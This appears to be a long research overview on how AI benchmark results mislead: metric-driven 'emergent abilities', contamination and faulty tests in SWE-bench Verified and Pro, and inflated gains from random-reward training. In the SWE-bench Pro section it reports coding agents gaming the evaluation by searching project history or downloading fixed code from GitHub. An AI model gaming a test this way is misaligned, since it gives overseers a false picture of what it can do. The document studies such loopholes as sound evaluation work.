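Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory by having four publicly available GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, performance improved steadily with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models had accuracy above zero. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

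For BIG-Bench, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relied mostly on published scores. It used an "emergence score", which compares a curve's total rise with its typical step, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics.

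BIG-Bench included LaMDA's outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore some of the multiple-choice tasks on which the model had shown emergent abilities. When they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps in performance disappeared.

They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar jump with networks trained to classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for labelling every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump on its own, but not that it produced every reported jump.

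Schaeffer and colleagues write that some earlier examples of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper should be read as a claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

### From a scoring rule to a forecast about AGI

Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) presented the correction to the public in much stronger terms in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article published ten days after the preprint. The article included the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and told readers that they need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It quoted Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

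The experiments don't support that. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how results would change when they rescored the outputs of existing models, but they did not use a set of small models to forecast what a larger, unseen model could do. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* She pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

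The word "emergent" added to the confusion because it has two meanings. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, distinguishes them. In the older meaning, an ability is emergent if developers discover it in a trained network without having designed it, which is true of nearly everything a neural network does. The newer meaning also requires the ability to appear suddenly and unpredictably with scale. The argument about metrics concerns only the newer meaning. Yet a commentary in Communications of the ACM, *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models*, denied in its title that any such properties exist.

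### Replies to the metric argument

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but argued that they still matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, he argued, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use. He thought a smooth metric would matter a great deal if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. The loss measurements in his own paper had not made such predictions possible.

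Wei also answered two objections about the charts. Some critics had attributed the apparent jumps to the logarithmic axis, which squeezes large differences in model size into a short distance. Wei redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic curve on an ordinary axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. Others had argued that any curve would look continuous with enough intermediate model sizes. Wei agreed that this was reasonable in theory, but replied that the curve would still be flat up to some point and then rise, and that researchers could not tell from the flat part where the rise would begin.

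His other evidence comes from tasks where changing the metric hadn't removed the jump. In one, models convert words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, and the loss itself has a large kink. On several tasks, metrics that give partial credit jumped at the same scale as exact match. The kink in the loss is the better evidence, because a metric can give partial credit and still change sharply. The partial-credit metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer with reference texts by their shared sequences of words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a version of ROUGE dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

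Berti and colleagues criticised the mirage experiments more directly. They argued that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also pointed out that the chart showing accuracy rising smoothly with model size, when measured on more test data, has a logarithmic vertical axis. On the longer answers, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% between the last two model sizes.

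They also objected to the emergence score, because Schaeffer and colleagues counted only scores above 100 as emergent. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score just 8.5 (a total rise of 85 points divided by a typical step of 10), though most people would call the last step a jump. The test with LaMDA and the Brier score covered only three tasks, one of which had shown no emergence even under the original metric. The arithmetic results still support the metric argument, but the BIG-Bench results are weaker than they appear from the headline numbers.

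### Tipping points under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss (the average loss on the general text they learn from) instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and used 12 benchmarks to test copies saved at regular intervals during training. Models of different sizes with the same loss got nearly the same scores.

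On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained under both.

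The Brier score also improved somewhat before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. For example, on four-option questions, a model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 halves that score to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA could have come from a similar shift towards less extreme probabilities, which Wei and colleagues had already noticed in larger models.

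Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, making the change more a bend in the curve than a jump. Loss is therefore a better quantity to watch than model size, but they knew the threshold only after some models had passed it. The threshold also depends on the text and on how developers split it into tokens.

A flat score can also hide two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on easy questions improved, declined, and then improved steadily. These opposite trends kept the overall score flat until performance on easy questions began to improve again, when the score rose sharply. In this case, a researcher could have seen the jump coming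 without a new metric by looking at easy and hard questions separately.

Some transitions are visible in the loss itself. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. The models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times, unless the share of biographies exceeded a critical level. A similar transition appeared with model size. Both showed up in the loss on held-out text, so a threshold in the scoring can't be the cause.

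### Different random seeds, different curves

Most scaling charts show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if researchers trained each size many times with different random seeds. As an invented example, suppose every training run scores either 5% or 95%, and the chance of the high score rises across five increasing sizes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily, from 14% to 32%, 50%, 68% and 86%. But a researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a few scores of 5% followed by 95%s, and report a sudden jump.

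Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers. They trained 200 models of each size on addition and 250 on a counting task, then tested them on longer problems than those in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a curve with a sharp jump and others a nearly straight one. The most common score on addition jumped at a certain size, while the chance of success rose gradually.

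To check whether exact match had created the two clusters, they used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The clusters remained, so in these tasks the jump in an individual run is real, and there is no single size at which the ability arrives.

But the models did need a minimum size. One-layer models never generalized to longer additions, however wide the researchers made them. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

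Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues approximated this with two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different resets for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The two clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001).

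The MMLU clusters differ mainly in whether a model has relearned the multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability. Guessing scores 25%, so a model near zero isn't even giving valid answers. The format may also contribute to the tipping point that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but it can't fully explain that shift, because scores on GSM8K's word problems, which have no answer options, began to rise at about the same loss. The 80 models also shared most of their original training, so they provide less evidence about random variation than 80 models trained from scratch would.

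### Thousands of models on a leaderboard

Kun Sun and Rong Wang's (2025) findings seem to contradict the reports of tipping points. According to Berti and colleagues, the pair analysed two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, one covering 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the other covering 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition as the number of parameters grew. Scores changed gradually, sometimes in waves, and stopped improving reliably above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

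This is good evidence that size alone doesn't set a common threshold for all models, but weaker evidence about any one family. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the first set. About 63% of the models were fine-tuned (existing models trained further), and 54% belonged to the Llama group of designs. Only 2% had between 35 and 80 billion parameters. The analysis fitted smooth curves across all the models, adjusting for design and type of training.

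If each family jumps at a different size, the average over many families will rise gradually. Parameter counts also blur the jumps because they don't reflect the amount of training data. Du and colleagues note that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data. Sun and Wang's gradual curves are therefore compatible with sharp changes in single runs, just as the gradual averages in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were.

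### Sharp, predictable or usable

The dispute combines three questions: whether a curve is sharp, whether anyone can predict it, and whether a usable ability appears suddenly. The answers can differ even for the same task.

How suddenly GPT-3's arithmetic appears to improve depends on the metric, but this is not true of MMLU in Du and colleagues' models or of the invented biographies. Apparent suddenness can also depend on whether a chart shows one run or an average. The claim that jumps are an artefact of scoring therefore holds for some of the best-known examples but is overstated as a general correction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

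A smooth curve is easier to extrapolate, but the forecast may still be useless. When a task has 100 steps that must all be right, a small error in the predicted accuracy per step can produce a large error in the predicted success rate. If a forecaster predicts that the next model will get each step right with probability 0.97, and the true figure is 0.99, the forecast success rate is 5% and the actual one is 37%. For many real tasks, nobody knows the steps in advance either. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) argues that, for this reason, even a perfect prediction of a model's loss may not tell researchers which new tasks it will solve. Wei observed that developers had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours remained unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

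Zhao and colleagues' results also make forecasting harder. Where outcomes form two clusters, a forecast has to give both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run, and developers usually train a very large model only once.

A usable ability can appear suddenly even when everything underlying it improves smoothly. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher with each week of training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty within a short time. A coach who measures jump height can see the progress earlier, but the athlete still can't clear the hurdle until the end. Developers also release models in widely spaced sizes. PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so a gradual trend could have looked like two big jumps to its users.

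For some purposes, an ability becomes usable before its measured accuracy rises sharply. A model that completes a task 5% of the time is of little use to someone who needs the right answer at the first attempt, but someone who can easily recognise a success, for instance because a program either runs or crashes, can try again. Twenty independent attempts give them a 64% chance of at least one success. On a test of 20 equally hard questions with one attempt each, the same model would score zero more than a third of the time.

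## SWE-bench: contaminated and faulty coding tests

A benchmark's questions can mislead researchers as badly as its metric can, especially if the model saw them in training. Researchers can check for this contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score falls.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for the GSM8K word problems. Writers working for the data company Scale AI produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so GSM1k doesn't seem to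 be harder.

Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, by up to 8%. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, as did Mistral Large, the strongest Mistral model. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

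The first version of the paper reported a larger drop, of up to 13%. Zhang and colleagues had used the test software's default settings, which cut answers off after 256 tokens. They later noticed that this stopped some models before they had finished reasoning, and raised the limit to 1,000. The cutoff may not explain the whole revision, because it could widen the gap only if it affected the new problems more than the old ones, and the set of problems also changed slightly. Scale AI's web page about the work still gives the 13% figure.

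Leaked questions don't fully explain the drops either. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions, a sign that they had trained on them, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had seen a few of the questions in training, yet their scores hardly dropped. Developers may also have trained models on very similar problems, or picked the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K. The models whose scores dropped could still reason. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

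### How a SWE-bench task works

Writing a matching set of new questions is much harder for software engineering, where one task can involve hundreds of thousands of lines of code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. A bug report or feature request on GitHub is called an issue. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, which contains the proposed change and often tests (short programs that check how the software behaves).

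Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and turned at least one failing test into a passing one. This left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, and has to produce a patch (a set of edits to the code). It never sees the tests. A script applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, plus others that passed before the fix and should still pass. The task counts as solved only if all of these tests pass.

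The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and Jimenez and colleagues concluded that models could resolve only the simplest issues. That conclusion depended on a test setup that understated what the models could do. A basic search program chose which files the model saw, and at one common setting it missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Better software around the model made a larger difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on an easier set of 300 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based system and 28.3% with a later system.

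The issues and their fixes were public, so models could have trained on them. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most other models also showed little difference. The researchers found this promising and thought models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing a later version of the code. But the test was weak, because a model that solves fewer than 5% of the older tasks can't score much lower on the newer ones, and the comparison didn't cover later models.

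### The 500 verified tasks

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming more autonomous, and suspected that the benchmark understated their abilities. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks.

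One of the rejected tasks came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that an option had no effect. The tests required the software to show a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

In August 2024 OpenAI released 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on this set, up from 16% on the original benchmark. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. This supported OpenAI's suspicion that faulty tasks had lowered scores.

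OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks. The warning had little effect on how people used the scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the scores became a regular part of launch announcements, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. People usually took a higher score on Verified to mean that a model was better at real software work.

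### The February 2026 audit

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This could have meant that the remaining tasks were too hard for current models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested this by auditing 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

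The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which requires an implementation detail that the description doesn't mention. In one task from pylint, a Python code checker, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that fixes the problem but gives its function a different name fails before the tests check its fix.

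Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description doesn't ask for. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues with a function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. A further 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults.

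59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. If a model without leaked knowledge could pass none of those 82, it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was less than 3 points below that, or about 14 tasks. So the tests could have caused most of the gap between the best models and a perfect score.

This ceiling is approximate. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model could pass a few by guessing the missing detail. The audit also covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. The other 362 may contain faults too, though presumably at a rate below 59.4%, since o3 could solve them reliably.

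### Models that knew the fixes

OpenAI noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One involved Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

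Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. Contamination could have raised GPT-5.2's score by more than that, because leaked knowledge can also help with sound tasks, or by less, because the model may have inferred some of the missing details from the surrounding code.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the reference fixes (the changes that the projects' own developers had made), and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some fixes. GPT-5.2 gave the exact new condition in one fix after seeing a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini produced the changed line when given only a task's identifier.

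These examples show that tasks had leaked into three companies' training data, but they don't measure the effect on scores. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same.

Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejected this kind of criticism in a post on X in June. He argued that models score close to 0% when such a benchmark first appears, even though its source material is already public, so they can't be answering from memory. This is a good reason to doubt that public code alone makes a benchmark easy, but it applies only to the models that existed when the benchmark came out. Later models can memorise more, and their training data may include years of discussion of the tasks.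 A partly remembered fix also becomes more useful once a model can navigate a large project.

### How much the leaks are worth

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two earlier attempts to measure contamination in SWE-bench. Aleithan and colleagues (2024) found that for 32.67% of successful patches, the solution was in the text of the issue or its comments, so a model could copy it without having memorized it. Liang and colleagues (2025) found that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 53% for tasks from other projects.

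In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models remembered the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Human experts showed a model one piece of an issue at a time, without any code, and checked whether it supplied details it hadn't yet seen. Each model did so for more than 65% of the tasks, and for more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual patch or the tests.

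Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects without changing what the software did. They reworded the issues, reordered the code within files, rewrote the code near each bug, and renamed files and functions. For example, a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The solve rates of the four models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

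A disguise could also lower scores by making the code harder to understand. To check this, the researchers disguised tasks from after the models' release. The models needed more steps, but their solve rates stayed about the same, so the drop on Verified probably comes from lost familiarity. Familiarity includes general knowledge of a project as well as memorised fixes. A model that knows Django well has an advantage on any Django bug, as a human expert would, and that is a real skill when the job involves Django.

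These figures suggest that contamination raises scores but doesn't account for most of them. Subtracting the largest drop, 14.4 points, from the best score of early 2026 leaves 66.5%, still twice what GPT-4o scored in 2024. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues mostly tested small, cheap models. Leaks of this size could explain all of the last 6 points gained, but not the whole rise since 2024. OpenAI's conclusion is therefore reasonable for the most recent gains but would be wrong for the benchmark's whole history.

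Scores have since passed the approximate ceiling. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified. It failed about 30 tasks, so it passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers called faulty. It may have already known the fixes, or it may have been better at guessing what the developers would have done. The reviewers may also have wrongly called some tasks impossible.

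Anthropic screened Mythos Preview's patches for signs of memorisation, such as copied code and comments. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the model's system card (the testing and safety report that accompanies a new model), says that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over earlier models however strict the screen was. This is good evidence that the model had improved, but weaker evidence for the score itself, because a screen for copied code can miss cases where the model remembers only the name of a parameter.

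Memorisation is easier to measure when a task has a short answer. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. Without tools or extended reasoning, it still scored 24.0%. Some of those answers came from long deductions, so Anthropic also looked at short responses alone and found that 15.1% were correct. Anthropic considers this figure the better upper limit on how much the model had memorised.

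### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The fixes are larger than Verified's, averaging 107 lines across four files, while 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Scale AI, which developed Pro, published 731 of the tasks and kept the rest private, including 276 based on code bought from startups.

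To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects with licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to release that software on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, though companies could still do so. To keep narrow tests from rejecting valid solutions, they added a list of requirements to each task and the names used in the tests. When they removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attributed the drop to tests that rejected valid solutions, although the additions also made the tasks clearer.

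Models first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with over 70% on benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified. In their conclusion, Deng and colleagues took this as evidence of a critical gap between current models and the demands of real software development. But the 23% came from runs that stopped once a model had spent $2 on a task. Without that cap, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting rose from 25.9% to 41.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 17.6% to 42.7%. The paper's abstract uses the higher results, reporting scores below 45%.

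The same cap makes later progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The lower figure matches GPT-5's capped result at its medium setting. The best uncapped score in Deng and colleagues' paper was 43.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Measured from that score, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

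Scores also depend on the agent software. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 37.4% with a plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's own coding agent. CAIS also found agents looking up the answers. Some searched the project's saved history for the fix, and others could download the corrected code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub in its own tests, but warned that other copies of the benchmark might still have these loopholes. An agent that uses one gets a higher score even if its training data contained nothing about the task.

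### The second retraction

In February OpenAI had checked Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified. It audited Pro's tests only after recommending the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which gave a count of 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Ganhotra dates the retraction to July 2026, five months after the recommendation, and points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate any model's score without the broken tasks.

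Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified. Some tests required unstated details, and some descriptions left out behaviour that the tests checked. A few descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

A model can pass a broken task, so it can score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks and failing 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model would still have passed 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the researcher counted, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers counted.

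Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. The agent review found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks, and the engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4%, about 69. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agent review's count, or 36 by the engineers'. Unless the reviewers were wrong to call these other tasks broken, the model must have passed each one by guessing a hidden requirement, remembering the fix or finding it in the project's history.

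### Errors that cancel out

Contamination and low-coverage tests raise scores, while tests that reject correct work lower them. All three can affect the same score. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, for example, a model can properly solve 60% of the tasks of each kind. Twenty of the tasks have overly strict tests. The model passes 8 of these because it has memorised the reference fixes, and it fails the other 12 because its solutions don't match the hidden details those tests require.

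| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Tasks the model can properly solve | Tasks it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests | 70 | 42 | 42 |
| Overly strict tests | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Low-coverage tests | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The score of 60% is correct only because the errors happen to cancel. An equally able model with no leaked knowledge would score 52% and wrongly appear worse. Fixing only one of the faults can also make the score less accurate. If the benchmark's owners removed the 10 tasks with low-coverage tests, the first model would pass 50 of the remaining 90, or 56%, although it can properly solve 60% of those 90.

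OpenAI's early reviews mainly looked for flaws that could make valid solutions fail. In 2024 its developers rated whether each task's description was too vague and whether its tests might reject valid solutions. They could also report tests that were too easy to pass, but only in a general comment box. The February 2026 audit examined tasks that o3 often failed, which left out any task that every model passed with an incomplete fix. It was therefore unlikely to find tests that accept bad solutions.

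## Random rewards: gains measured from a low baseline

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound, researchers can overestimate the gain from a training method if the starting score is too low. This error explains much of a strange result from 2025, when researchers rewarded a language model's answers at random and its mathematics score rose by more than 20 points.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to each question, and a program compares the final answer in each with the stored correct answer, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens in the rewarded responses more likely and those in the others less likely.

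Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. These numbers, called advantages, determine whether training makes each answer more or less likely, and how strongly.

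Suppose a coin toss replaces the checking program. Right and wrong answers are then equally likely to get a positive advantage, so the updates cancel out on average. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues explain that no change to the model can raise its expected reward, so the score averaged over many runs should stay flat. A single run can still drift because its coin tosses won't cancel exactly.

### What random rewards did to Qwen

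*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training. Correct rewards added 29.1 points and random rewards added 21.4. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer added 24.1. Even a reward for putting any answer in a box, the format the checking program looks for, added 13.8.

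Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo, two model families from other developers, and often made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that use very little correct feedback, and these too worked well on Qwen models but seldom on others. Because many researchers were testing new methods only on Qwen, Shao and colleagues urged them to include other families.

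In their first blog post, Shao and colleagues wrote that the findings had "shocked" them. They concluded in their June 2025 paper that the training must somehow be bringing out useful reasoning the model had learned earlier, and left the exact mechanism for future work. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, went further in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, calling such results strong support for the theory that this late stage of training mainly extracts abilities a model already has.

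### Clipping and solutions written as code

Their proposed mechanism starts with clipping, a limit built into GRPO. The algorithm makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping discourages any token's probability from moving more than about 20% from its value before those updates. Within that range, random pushes up and down cancel out. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further pushes up but still allows pushes down, so on average the probability falls back. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping blocks only further pushes down, so on average it rises again.

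A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.6 and 0.4. A token at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, so it gets the upward correction but never the downward one. Over many updates, this should make common habits more common, whatever the rewards are.

Shao and colleagues found that the model had a habit of writing solutions as Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. It did this in about 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

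With 65% of answers using code, the two accuracies average to 49.4%, which matches the starting score. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising that share to 90% would have lifted the score to 57.6%, and raising it to 100% would have lifted it to 60.9%. By this rough estimate, writing more code would explain about 8 of the 21.4 points gained, and at most 11.5. The real effect could be even smaller if the model tended to use code on easier problems. The answers must therefore also have improved in some other way.

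The effect also does not require code. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model benefited from spurious rewards (rewards unrelated to correctness, such as random ones) on two tasks, although it almost never wrote code before or after training.

### The missing 15 points

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including this one. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below what other researchers had published for the same models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they took a baseline of 64.3% from a study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu had co-written. Random rewards had brought the model to 70.8%, so the gain shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5 when measured from this higher baseline.

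Several ordinary test settings can lower a baseline, and the prompt format matters most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, not yet trained on conversations, but its official chat template wraps each question in dialogue markers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. A model can also solve a problem but leave the answer outside the box, where the checking program won't find it. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt shows the model the expected format.

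Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing it could move a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. A limit on answer length can cut off a solution before its last line, as it did in the first version of the GSM1k study. If training then teaches a model to put its answer in the box or to finish sooner, its score rises even though it hasn't become better at mathematics.

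In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team reported that adding meaningless "lorem ipsum" placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, without any training. The placeholder text also beat every sensible prompt they tried.

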